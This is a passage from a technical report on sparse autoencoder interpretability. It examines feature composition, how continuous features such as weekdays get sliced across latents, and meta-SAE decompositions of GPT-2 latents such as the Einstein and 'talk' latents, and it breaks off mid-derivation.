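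The same thing happens for any activation that takes more than one latent to rebuild. If the decoder directions have length 1, then

$$\sum_i f_i \;\ge\; \Big\|\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|$$

The left side is the L1 penalty, and the right side is the length of the vector that the latents add up to. The two are equal only when all the active latents point the same way. So an SAE can reduce the penalty by adding a latent that points at a common activation, whether or not the language model uses that direction. In the extreme case, the result is Leo Gao's SAE with one latent per data point.

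Dictionary size limits composition, since a latent used for blue squares is not available for a feature that has no latent yet. Suppose blue squares make up a fraction *p* of inputs and a missing feature of strength 1 appears on a fraction *q*. The combined latent lowers the loss by 0.59λ*p*. A latent for the missing feature removes an error of 1 and adds a penalty of λ, so it lowers the loss by about (1 − λ)*q*. At λ = 0.1, blue squares must be about 15 times as common as the missing feature before the combined latent lowers the loss more. A narrow dictionary still lacks latents for common features, and adding those lowers the loss more than adding combinations. As the dictionary widens, the features still missing become rarer, and latents for common combinations start to reduce the loss more.

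This works only if two features often occur together, though they don't have to be correlated. If two unrelated features each appear on 1% of inputs, the pair appears on only 0.01%, and a latent for it saves very little.

In the GPT-2 SAEs, L0 rises and then levels off as dictionaries grow. It would fall if composition were the only effect of widening. The reduction in L0 from composition is visible only in the swaps, presumably because the wider SAEs also activate latents for other details of the input.

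### How a combined latent scores against its parts

The stitching rule judges a latent by its best cosine similarity with the smaller SAE, so it matters how close a combination lies to its parts. For a latent **c** that combines *n* perpendicular parts **p**₁ to **p**ₙ equally,

$$\mathbf{c} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{p}_i, \qquad \cos(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{p}_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

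The score is 0.71 for a combination of two equal parts, 0.58 for three and 0.50 for four. (This calculation is the report's own, not Leask and colleagues'.) With a threshold of 0.7, a two-part combination narrowly counts as a reconstruction latent. A three-part combination, such as the large blue square mentioned earlier, counts as novel, although it holds nothing that the smaller SAE lacks. If the smaller SAE's latents are slightly off, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the true parts, the two-part score drops to about 0.67 and that combination also counts as novel. The lower threshold of 0.4 for the Gemma pair counts combinations of up to six equal parts as reconstruction latents.

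Inserting the latent should expose the mistake, since duplicating three well-rebuilt parts raises the squared error by 3. Only 29 of the 657 novel latents in the step from 768 to 1,536 raised the error, so sums of well-covered parts can't account for many of them. A combination could still lower the error if the smaller SAE supplies less than half of what the latent adds. This is also the narrowest pair in the series, where we should expect the least composition if the argument about rare features is right.

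### Composed features in toy models

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders and colleagues tested whether SAEs learn combinations of features. Their data had four features in two sets of two, and each input normally contained one feature from each set, at a random strength between 0 and 1. A tiny network learned to compress the four numbers into two and then recover them. It stored the two features of one set at opposite ends of one axis, and those of the other set at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. The researchers then trained SAEs on the compressed activations and checked whether the latents lay along the axes, which would mean they represented single features, or along the diagonals, which would mean they represented pairs with one feature from each set.

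Two columns below give the average L1 penalty for rebuilding the inputs exactly with four latents, either on the axes or on the diagonals. These figures are not from their post.

| Inputs | What the SAEs learned | L1 cost, separate | L1 cost, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features at equal strength | Mostly pairs; only one of five runs found even one separate feature | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Two features at independent strengths | Pairs, at almost every setting | 1.00 | 0.94 |
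| As above, but 75% of inputs have one feature alone | Sometimes separate features, sometimes pairs | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The equal-strength result is weaker than it looks. A commenter pointed out that these inputs all lie on the diagonals, so the pairs describe the data better than the supposed true features. The lead author agreed that the features in that dataset were not the intended ones. Another commenter objected that the SAE has no information about which axes the experimenters intended, and that four latents on the diagonals capture the activations as fully as four on the axes.

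The independent-strength version is better evidence, because the inputs fill a whole square and SAEs still learn the pairs. The table shows that the L1 penalty is lower for the pairs there, though only by 6%. In the last version, where most inputs contain a single feature, separate latents have the lower penalty. By the same arithmetic, this becomes true once about a fifth of the inputs contain a single feature. So the pairs that SAEs still learned in the last version probably come from training that got stuck, not from the penalty. Demian Till made a similar point in the comments about the equal-strength runs, many of which hadn't reached the lowest possible loss.

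These toy models don't test the effect of dictionary width, because two sets of two features give four features and four pairs, so separate latents and pairs need equally large dictionaries. With *k* features in each set there are 2*k* features and *k*² pairs, and each pair becomes rarer as *k* grows. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to go back to the separate features in that case. The toy models support the claim that a sparsity penalty can produce combinations, but not that a wider dictionary produces more of them. *Sparse but Wrong* traces the mixing of correlated features to an L0 that is too low, so the amount of composition also depends on the sparsity setting.

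### When the language model does the combining

Leask and colleagues also cite *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) for the prediction that the sparsity penalty makes SAEs learn combinations, but that paper's argument is about the language model. A network that only adds up features can't represent how they relate, because a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck would give the same sum. To tell them apart, a network must bind features together somehow, and the binding would affect what an SAE finds.

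One possibility is that the network passes the second item through a fixed matrix *A* before adding it:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} + A\mathbf{y}$$

If **x** and **y** are both built from the same *m* feature directions, each direction **v** also appears as *A***v**. If *A* is a random matrix, **v** and *A***v** are nearly perpendicular. An SAE trained on **r** would then find about 2*m* directions, two for each concept, and nothing in the dictionary would mark them as a pair. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. They suggest looking for a single matrix that maps many latents onto their apparent duplicates. Finding one would be strong evidence that echo features exist.

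The other possibility is that the network multiplies every number in **x** by every number in **y**, then compresses the products back to the original number of dimensions. This gives each pair of features its own direction, so *m* features could produce up to *m*² directions, or a million from a thousand features. Wattenberg and Viégas see a possible sign of this in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, which has one latent for prepositions in scientific contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. But they ran no experiments and describe their arguments as conjectural.

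The direction of a combined latent depends on whether the SAE or the language model made the combination. If the SAE made it, the direction is roughly the sum of its parts. If the language model multiplies features, the direction for a pair may not resemble either part, and a dictionary with only the parts can't rebuild it. Inserting a latent for the pair would then rightly lower the error, because the model has a separate direction for the pair. In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till proposed checking whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose is close to a weighted sum of the directions for "the" and for mathematical prose.

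### Slicing a continuous feature

The weekday latent that splits into single days doesn't fit the colour-and-shape picture, because Monday isn't "weekday" plus some other feature that occurs elsewhere. In several language models, the days lie in order around a ring in activation space.

A commenter on the stitching post used this to predict that the weekday latent would split into three as the dictionary grows, then into seven, and then stop. The first split would be into three because latents only fire in positive amounts, so it takes at least three of them to reach every point of a plane. One of the authors replied that the results did not quite match this prediction, because they had found latents that fire on several days as well as latents for single days.

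Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) studied the general case in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface instead of lying along one direction. Their simplest example is a circle in a plane, and they trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on it. The latents spread around the circle, each firing on its own arc, and adding more latents kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens.

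The L1 cost explains why. With *n* evenly spaced latents and an ideal encoder, two neighbouring latents can rebuild any point on the circle exactly, at an average cost of

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

This is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. It approaches 1 but never reaches it, so one more latent always helps a little. The step from 4 to 8 is also composition, because each new latent lies halfway between two old ones, as "blue square" lies between "blue" and "square". Till had pointed out that if blue and square occur together in varying proportions, an SAE can learn several combinations of them, one for each common mixture.

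This is why a continuous feature has no natural number of units. Adding more latents always lowers the loss, and rotating a set of latents around the circle gives another set that does equally well. The days of the week are a partial exception because there are only seven, so one latent per day already minimizes the loss, while for temperature the loss keeps falling as latents are added. The number of dimensions does stay fixed, at two for the plane of the circle, however many latents the SAE puts in it.

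### How many latents one feature can absorb

Slicing would do little harm if it took a few dozen latents. The worry is that a common continuous feature could absorb most of a wide dictionary. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of dividing *N* latents among features:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here *pᵢ* is how often feature *i* occurs, *nᵢ* is the number of latents it gets and *Lᵢ* is the loss that remains on it. One latent is enough for an ordinary feature, and a second doesn't reduce the loss further. If all features were like that, an SAE with *N* latents would find the *N* most common ones. The loss on a feature manifold may instead fall slowly, as *n*<sup>−β</sup>, so the thousandth latent still reduces the loss slightly on every input where the feature occurs.

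The outcome depends on how fast features become rare. If the frequency of the *i*th most common feature falls as *i*<sup>−(1+α)</sup> and every feature has the same slow loss curve, the number of features found grows in proportion to *N* when α is smaller than β. When α is larger, it grows only as *N*<sup>(1+β)/(1+α)</sup>, and the share of latents that find a new feature shrinks towards zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, even though only the most common feature was continuous.

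Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this regime. They measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, which is low enough to make the bad case plausible. To estimate α, they looked at how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope SAEs. The frequencies fall with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, and they suggested an α between 0.5 and 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, which would make α negative and put these SAEs in the harmless regime. Since latents needn't match features one to one, the estimate is weak evidence either way.

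Their strongest counterevidence comes from features that vary in strength. When they trained SAEs on points at varying distances from the centre, the SAEs stopped slicing. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. This is probably because a latent picks out a narrow arc by firing only above a threshold, and a threshold low enough for weak inputs lets in too wide an arc when the input is strong. Real features seem to vary in strength, so this may limit slicing in practice.

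They also looked for slicing directly. If thousands of latents lay on one small manifold, many would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. In the Gemma Scope SAEs they checked, at most about a hundred latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE where they looked closer, each of those neighbours was dead, meaning it never fired in 250 million tokens. This is good evidence against massive slicing in those SAEs, but it doesn't rule out moderate slicing, since even 24 latents evenly spaced around a circle have a cosine similarity of only about 0.97 with their nearest neighbours.

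### Slices in a real language model

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found moderate slicing in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They first checked that the model uses these shapes. When they moved an activation along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. They then trained SAEs of five designs on the same layer and counted how many latents it took to rebuild each curve.

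Each latent covered only part of the curve, and the parts overlapped. The reconstruction therefore kept improving well past the few latents that would be enough if they acted as coordinates for the whole curve. On the temperature curve, according to Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one latent fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat. On the curve for years, most of the SAEs learned some latents that fire on years with the same last digit and others that represent the decade.

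Bhalla and colleagues show that SAEs slice continuous features, but they did not isolate the effect of width, so their result does not show that wider SAEs slice more finely. On their synthetic data, changing only the number of active latents switched an SAE between a compact description and an overlapping one.

Slices are harder to distinguish from new features than combinations are. Suppose each single-day direction has a part that all days share and a part specific to that day. Its cosine similarity with the general weekday latent depends only on the shared part, and it falls below 0.71 once the day-specific part makes up more than half of the squared length. Past that same point, inserting the single-day latent into the smaller SAE also reduces reconstruction error. Both stitching tests can therefore classify a slice as novel even when the smaller SAE already had the feature and only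 represented it less precisely.

Slicing a circle can supply only a few novel latents, though, because a plane has room for only seven directions whose pairwise cosine similarities are all below 0.7. Features with more dimensions have room for far more, and so do combinations. Two three-part combinations that share two parts have a cosine similarity of only 0.67, so each would count as novel next to the other. So if new features don't explain the steady 40% of novel latents in the widest GPT-2 SAEs, then combinations and slices of higher-dimensional features are much better candidates than slices of circles like the days of the week.

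## Atomicity: training an autoencoder on another autoencoder's decoder directions

If many latents in a wide SAE are combinations of simpler directions, researchers should be able to take them apart. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, by Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, proposes doing this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. A meta-SAE looks for all the parts of a latent at once. This is better than comparing the latent with one other latent at a time, because a combination may not be very similar to any single part. Leask and colleagues base their claim that latents are often not atomic on this method.

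### The procedure

The starting point is the GPT-2 Small SAE with 49,152 latents, one of the eight from the stitching experiments. The researchers set its encoder aside and keep only the decoder directions, each of which is a vector of 768 numbers. These 49,152 vectors are the entire training set. The meta-SAE learns to rebuild each of them from a shared list of 2,304 directions, the meta-latents:

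$$\mathbf{d}_i \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{j=1}^{2304} a_{ij}\,\mathbf{m}_j$$

Here **d**ᵢ is the decoder direction of latent *i*, **m**ⱼ is the direction of meta-latent *j*, *a*ᵢⱼ is that meta-latent's activation on latent *i*, and **b** is an offset. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of decoder directions and pass them through the meta-SAE's encoder, which gives each direction 2,304 scores, one per meta-latent.
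2. Keep the highest scores in the whole batch, four times as many as there are directions, and set the rest to zero.
3. Rebuild each direction by adding up its remaining meta-latents, weighted by their scores.
4. Adjust the meta-SAE's weights to reduce the squared difference between the rebuilt directions and the real ones.

The meta-SAE is an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, except that it is trained on the first SAE's decoder directions. The first SAE learned those directions from text, and the researchers later look at texts to work out what each meta-latent means, but training the meta-SAE involves no tokens. How often a latent fires therefore has no influence on the meta-SAE, and a latent for a very common word counts exactly as much as a latent for a rare one.

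The method is informative only if the meta-dictionary is small. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues note that a meta-SAE with as many entries as the original SAE would just learn the same latents. Levinson (2026), whose *MetaSAEs* turns the method into a training penalty, points out that a much smaller dictionary can't store each direction separately, so it has to learn directions that many latents share. With 2,304 meta-latents and about four active per direction, each meta-latent is active for about 85 latents on average.

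The researchers chose BatchTopK partly because it lets the number of parts differ from latent to latent. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) reports that one SAE trained on ordinary activations used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection within each batch, so a direction's decomposition no longer depends on the other directions in its batch. The threshold is the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches.

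The training rule fixes the average at four meta-latents per direction, so that number is not a finding about GPT-2. Even a dictionary of perfectly atomic latents would get about four. The evidence on atomicity has to come from how well the meta-latents reconstruct a direction and whether they make sense as its parts.

The two publications describe the training differently:

| | Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024) | Leask and colleagues (2025) |
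|---|---|---|
| Directions per batch | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| Stated length of training | 2,000 batches | 2,000 epochs |
| Passes through the data | about 667 | 2,000 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 24,000 |

One publication reports training for 2,000 batches and the other for 2,000 epochs, so one of the units may be a mistake. Both list the same parts for the latents they share, so either the longer training made no visible difference or the examples come from a single meta-SAE. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues chose the meta-dictionary's size and sparsity through what they call limited experimentation, weighing reconstruction against interpretability.

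### The Einstein latent

One latent in the 49,152-latent SAE fires on references to Albert Einstein. Six meta-latents are active on its decoder direction:

| Meta-latent | Activation | Activation squared |
|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | 0.096 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| German names, locations and words | 0.21 | 0.044 |
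| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | 0.036 |
| Total | | 0.369 |

The list mixes facts about Einstein, his field and the spelling of his name. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues' explanation is that a model processing his name probably also represents Germany, physics and fame, so it is sparser for one latent to add them all. They also noticed that the physics meta-latent is about electricity and energy, although Einstein worked mainly on relativity and quantum mechanics. Relativity is a rarer concept, and a meta-latent has to be useful for dozens of latents to be learned.

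The decomposition describes what the Einstein latent adds to the reconstruction, not when it fires. Its decoder direction shares a component with those of other German-related latents, but this doesn't mean that it fires on German names. *Exploring Decomposability of SAE Features*, a small follow-up, tested firing instead. It used ChatGPT to name five parts of each latent in a random sample from Gemma Scope and to write sentences about each part, then checked whether the latent fired on them. About 35% of the latents fired for all five parts. About a third fired for none, often because a sentence described something, such as curly braces, without containing it. A latent can fail this test and still have a decoder direction that splits neatly, so these figures neither confirm nor contradict the meta-SAE results.

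The activations allow a rough estimate of how much of the Einstein direction the six meta-latents account for. Suppose that the decoder direction and all six meta-latent directions have length 1, that the six are perpendicular to one another, that each activation is the best-fitting one, and that the offset is negligible. The share of the squared length that they cover is then the sum of the squared activations:

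$$0.31^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.21^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.19^2 \approx 0.37$$

On these assumptions, the rebuilt direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.61 with the original and leaves almost two thirds of the squared length unexplained. The six directions are probably not all perpendicular, since those for science and astronomy surely overlap. If every pair had a cosine similarity of just 0.1, the same activations would explain about 0.55 of the squared length.

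Either way, the six meta-latents leave out a large part of the direction. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues write that "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents", and they leave open whether the remainder is unique to Einstein or could be decomposed further. The meta-latents therefore show that the Einstein latent shares parts with other latents, but not that it consists only of those parts.

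### Better and worse decompositions

Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues give three more examples, which they describe as slightly cherry-picked:

| SAE latent | Meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Rugby | Sports activities; words starting with R; Ireland; sports leagues; activities or processes |
| The Android operating system | Mobile phones; operating systems; California cities |
| Democratic principles and social equality | Conjunctions of phrases related to emotions; cultural identity and politics; personal development; regulation and policy |

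The rugby list is about as good as the Einstein one. "Mobile phones" and "operating systems" together nearly define Android, but "California cities" is a strange third part. It could be there because Google, which develops Android, has its headquarters in California. But it is easy to invent a story like this for almost any part, which is a reason not to rely on examples alone.

The decomposition of the democracy latent is poor. Two of its meta-latents relate to politics, but emotions and personal development do not, and none of the four descriptions mentions voting, rights or equality. Someone who saw only these descriptions would be unlikely to guess that the latent is about democracy. Leask and colleagues' table of examples includes Einstein, rugby and Android but not democracy.

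Some meta-latents have no clear meaning. The most frequent one is active for about 980 of the SAE's latents (2%), more than eleven times the average. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues suspect it is a kind of average direction that covers whatever the other meta-latents explain badly.

The post also gives latents 42 and 0 as randomly selected examples. Latent 42 fires on phrases such as "parted ways" and "parted company". Its meta-latents are for ending or stopping, for phrases like "ramp down" and "iron out", for words related to "part" and "portion", for crossings or boundaries, and for collaborations. These make sense, although the one for "part" and "portion" is presumably there because "parted" contains "part". Latent 0 fires on phrases such as "sheet of" and "wall of". Four of its five meta-latents concern "of" phrases or physical descriptions, and the fifth is for user prompts with "to".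 The post prints the same five activations for both latents, from 0.35 down to 0.18, which is almost certainly a copying mistake.

### How much of the directions the meta-latents rebuild

Across all 49,152 decoder directions, Leask and colleagues report that the meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance. This is the share of the directions' spread around their average that the rebuilt versions capture:

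$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \|\mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|\mathbf{d}_i - \bar{\mathbf{d}}\|^2}$$

In this formula, **d̂**ᵢ is the rebuilt version of direction *i* and **d̄** is the average of all the directions.

The 55% is far more than meta-latents pointing in random directions would explain. In 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would cover only about 5% of a typical vector's squared length. The wide SAE's latents therefore share far more structure than random directions would, and four meta-latents capture much of it.

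However, the meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained. A reconstruction that explains 55% of a direction's variance has a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the original, just above the 0.7 threshold that the stitching experiments used to match latents. The average also doesn't show how many latents are compounds. It would be about 55% whether the meta-SAE captured roughly half of every direction or captured half of the directions almost completely and the others hardly at all. In the second case, many latents could still be atomic.

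*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later measured how explained variance changes with dictionary size, using meta-SAEs trained on dictionaries of 2,304 to 36,864 latents. Each meta-SAE was a quarter of the size of the dictionary it decomposed and used four active meta-latents on average. For ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, explained variance rose with dictionary size and reached 55% at the largest size. For Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested design discourages broad latents from splitting, it stayed roughly constant and was 42% at the largest size.

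This is evidence for the prediction that wider dictionaries contain more combinations. The larger meta-SAEs had more meta-latents to choose from, which alone might have raised the figure, but the nested SAEs had the same advantage and their figure hardly changed. The agreement with Leask and colleagues' 55.47% is a coincidence, since their meta-dictionary was less than a twentieth the size of the SAE.

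However, explained variance doesn't distinguish combinations from slices. The 24 latents that an SAE spread around a circle all lie in one plane. Four meta-latents, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, would therefore explain 100% of their variance with at most two active at a time, even though none of the 24 latents stands for a pair of concepts. Someone has to read the meta-latents to find out whether they stand for concepts.

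### Guessing a latent from its parts

Leask and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to describe the latents and meta-latents. They first showed it texts on which an SAE latent fires to varying degrees and asked for a description of the latent. For each meta-latent, they then gave it the descriptions and strongest examples of the SAE latents on which the meta-latent is active, and asked what those latents had in common. They used the answer as the meta-latent's description.

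In the multiple-choice test, GPT-4o-mini receives the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one SAE latent and picks that latent's description from a list of five. The other four descriptions belong to latents drawn at random from the same SAE. On a random sample of 1,000 latents, it picked the right description 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the meta-latent descriptions clearly carry information about the latents.

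The result is weaker evidence that the decompositions are correct. With random alternatives, the question is usually whether a science-and-Germany latent is about Einstein or something like rugby, and one good meta-latent can be enough to answer it. Alternatives such as Edison or Newton would be a much harder test, because the model would need the whole list of meta-latents. There is also some leakage, because each meta-latent's description comes from the latents on which it is active, including the one in the question. An average meta-latent covers about 85 latents, so the leakage is probably small for most of them, but it could matter for those that cover only a few.

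The errors are also hard to interpret. When GPT-4o-mini picks the wrong latent, the decomposition may be bad, or one of the automatic descriptions may be vague or wrong. Leask and colleagues report no comparison score for other ways of choosing the parts, such as using the descriptions of the nearest latents in a small SAE, so it is unclear how much of the 73% depends on the meta-SAE.

Explained variance is evidence about whether latents are geometrically atomic, and the guessing test is evidence about whether they are semantically atomic. Neither shows that GPT-2 uses a latent's parts separately. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues tried to test this by editing facts about cities.

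### Meta-latents and the latents of small SAEs

A natural guess is that a meta-SAE finds roughly what a small SAE would have found from the activations directly. If so, the latents of a wide SAE are combinations of things that narrow SAEs already represent. The Einstein latent's closest neighbours in two ordinary SAEs show the pattern:

| Rank | Closest latents in the 3,072-latent SAE | Closest latents in the 49,152-latent SAE |
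|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economics, maths or physics (0.39) | "Physics" (0.50) |
| 2 | Science and scientists (0.39) | Famous scientists and philosophers (0.49) |
| 3 | Prominent figures (0.37) | "Astronomer" (0.47) |
| 4 | Germany or Germans (0.31) | Edison (0.47) |
| 5 | Astronomical terms (0.30) | Famous writers and philosophers (0.45) |
| 6 | Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations (0.29) | "Scientist" (0.43) |

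The numbers in brackets are cosine similarities. The small SAE's list contains science, fame, Germany and astronomy, as does the meta-SAE's. The wide SAE's list has closer matches, but several are concepts similar to Einstein rather than components of the Einstein concept. Edison, for example, matches because both men were famous and worked with electricity. A wide dictionary contains many such similar concepts, so the method needs a small one.

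The meta-latents aren't identical to the small SAE's latents. For example, the astronomical latent in the 3,072-latent SAE fires mostly on the Moon, the Earth, planets and asteroids, while the corresponding meta-latent also covers galaxies, black holes, astronauts and *Star Wars*. But many of the directions are close enough to count as matches, and Leask and colleagues take this to support the view that wide SAEs build their latents from those of narrow ones. The meta-latents also overlap less with one another than the wide SAE's latents do, but their smaller number is enough to explain this, since the 3,072-latent SAE shows about the same amount of overlap.

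Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues tested the similarity more directly by replacing each meta-latent with the most similar decoder direction they could find in four SAEs with 768 to 6,144 latents. They measured how well the altered meta-SAE reconstructed the wide SAE's decoder directions, before and after training its encoder for another 5,000 epochs to suit the new directions. As a baseline, they replaced the meta-latents with random directions.

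With the retrained encoder, the borrowed directions did only slightly worse than the original meta-latents, which were trained so that sparse combinations of them would reconstruct the wide SAE's latents. The narrow SAEs learned the borrowed directions from GPT-2's activations, without access to the wide SAE. This result is therefore the best evidence in either publication that wide SAEs reuse directions that narrow ones find.

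The random baseline is easy to beat, however. By the estimate above, random directions would cover only about 5% of the squared length, and almost any direction taken from an SAE on the same layer should do better. A stricter control, which neither publication reports, would draw 2,304 latents at random from the wide SAE. If these did as well as the small SAEs' latents, the test would show only that decoder directions from this layer cluster in the same regions, not that the small SAEs' latents are the parts that make up the wide SAE's latents.

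Similar directions don't guarantee similar decompositions. To compare the decompositions, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues drew two graphs of the wide SAE's 49,152 latents. The first links two latents if they share an active meta-latent. The second links them if both are close enough to the same latent of the 3,072-latent SAE. They chose the cut-off for closeness so that both graphs had the same number of links. The graphs shared only 28.92% of their links.

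That overlap is still far more than chance would produce. If all meta-latents were equally common, the first graph would link about 8 million pairs of latents, or 0.7% of all possible pairs. Two unrelated graphs of that density would share about 0.7% of their links. Uneven use of the meta-latents would raise the expected overlap, but probably not beyond a few percent. So the two methods agree considerably about which latents are related, but most links depend on the method.

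Part of the disagreement may come from the linking rules instead of the directions. In a meta-SAE, the meta-latents compete, and only about four are active on each latent. A cosine cut-off has no such competition, so a broad latent in the small SAE can link to many latents even when other directions describe them better. Using a sparse method to decompose the wide SAE's latents into the small SAE's latents would make the comparison fairer. One author wrote in the comments that they hadn't tried this but expected many of the results to look similar.

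Another possible reason is that the two dictionaries are trained on different data. A commenter noted that concepts appear in an ordinary SAE's training data as often as they occur in text, while a meta-SAE is trained on each decoder direction equally often. The meta-SAE should therefore have coarser meta-latents for common concepts and finer ones for rare concepts, provided the rare concepts are frequent enough to have latents in the wide SAE. The commenter suggested reducing the difference by sampling each direction in proportion to its latent's average activation. One of the authors found this plausible and added that meta-SAE training also more strongly favors features that split a lot, since one such meta-latent helps to reconstruct many latents.

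### The "talk" latent

In the last experiment, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues applied the method to feature splitting. They trained a separate meta-SAE on all 195,840 decoder directions from the eight GPT-2 SAEs, which range in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. They then looked for latents in one SAE that had several matches above 0.7 in the next.

In the 24,576-latent SAE, one latent fires on the word "talk", and only one meta-latent, for talking and speaking, is active on it. In the 49,152-latent SAE, it splits into seven latents, of which the post lists six:

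| Latent in the 49,152-latent SAE | Meta-latents besides "talking/speaking" |
|---|---|
| "Talk" as a noun | Verbs used as nouns; "conversation", "discussion" or "interview" |
| "Talk" as the first word of a sentence | Verbs in the imperative |
| "Talk" in the future, as in "let's talk about" | "Let's" or "I want to"; regarding a topic |
| "Talk" | None |
| "Talking" as an adjective, as in "talking point" | Verbs as participial adjectives; profane or explicit language |
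| "Talking" or "chatting" | "Conversation", "discussion" or "interview" |

All six latents contain the original talking-and-speaking meta-latent, but the way they were selected made this almost certain. The researchers chose latents whose cosine similarity with the "talk" latent was above 0.7, so at least 49% of each one's squared length lies along that latent's direction, which is also the direction the meta-latent represents.

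The additional meta-latents are more informative, because the selection didn't determine what they would be. Most of them represent grammatical roles that other verbs can also have, such as the imperative or a verb used as a noun. The narrower latents therefore look like combinations of a word and a role, unlike the single-day latents that split off from a weekday latent. This account doesn't cover everything, because the "talking point" latent has an odd meta-latent for profane language, and one of the six narrower latents has the same single meta-latent as the original.

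The mixture of training data may explain why the broad "talk" latent has only one meta-latent, as Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues note, and it is a simpler explanation than atomicity. Several of the eight SAEs probably have a latent for this broad concept, with nearly the same decoder direction. The training set then contains several near-copies of that direction, and a meta-latent devoted to it reduces the error on every copy. A narrow latent that exists only in the widest SAEs has fewer copies, so the meta-SAE is more likely to build it from shared parts.

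The same explanation applies to their more general finding that latents from smaller SAEs activate fewer meta-latents on average. Smaller SAEs may have simpler latents, or their latents may just have more near-copies in the meta-SAE's training data. To help distinguish these possibilities, one could train a meta-SAE on the 49,152-latent dictionary alone and use it to decompose the "talk" latent from the 24,576-latent SAE. The training data would then contain no copies from the smaller dictionaries.

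## What a decomposition proves about the language model

In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues draw a conclusion about GPT-2 itself from the way decoder directions divide. They write that SAEs "may not find the basic units of LLM computation" and may find common combinations of those units instead. Leask and colleagues also define canonical units as building blocks of a model's computation. The argument has four steps, though neither publication numbers them:

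1. A latent's decoder direction is approximately a sum of a few meta-latents.
2. A person can recognise the meta-latents as parts of the latent's meaning.
3. A latent that divides in this way is not atomic.
4. The latent is therefore not a basic unit of the language model's computation.

### Where "atomic" changes its meaning

The argument moves between the geometric, semantic and causal senses of "atomic":

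| Sense | A latent is atomic in this sense if | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | its decoder direction is not close to a sum of a few other directions | Step 1 |
| Semantic | its meaning has no simpler parts that a person would name | Step 2 |
| Causal | the model's behaviour never depends on one part of it separately from the rest | Step 4 |

Step 3 doesn't specify whether it is meant in a geometric, semantic or causal sense. In the geometric or semantic sense, it follows from the first two steps almost by definition, but it doesn't yet support any conclusion about computation. The conclusion follows easily if step 3 is causal, but then the first two steps don't support step 3. Either way, the argument needs a causal experiment.

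A latent can be divisible in one of these senses but not in another. Latents spaced around a circle are sums of two axes that need not mean anything. Conversely, a model could represent "greyhound" with a direction perpendicular to the one for "dog", although "dog" is part of the meaning of "greyhound". A latent can also divide in both geometry and meaning without dividing causally. Suppose a later layer responds only when the total along the directions for "blue" and "square" exceeds 1.5. A blue square gives a total of 2, and either part alone gives 1. Removing "blue" then has the same effect as removing "square", and nothing the model does depends on just one of them.

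It isn't enough for each part to have some effect. Apart from a rescaling, the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activation, and for any weights **w**,

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{q}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{q}$$

Even if a researcher splits the vector arbitrarily, the parts affect the model's output. A causal division needs parts with different effects. For example, changing one part can change the model's answer about Einstein's nationality but not its answer about his profession.

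### The leftover and the bookkeeping

Step 1 is only approximately true, since the meta-SAE leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained. If the leftover in the Einstein direction is a component that no other latent shares, the latent would still be a compound, because it mixes this component with science, fame and Germany. But the language model would have a separate direction for Einstein, which might be atomic, and the SAE's only error would be combining that direction with other features.

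A perfect reconstruction would leave a different problem. Einstein was German-born, so let's assume that a feature for "German" is active whenever the one for Einstein is. Write **g** and **e** for their directions and *a* and *b* for their activations. Then, for any number μ,

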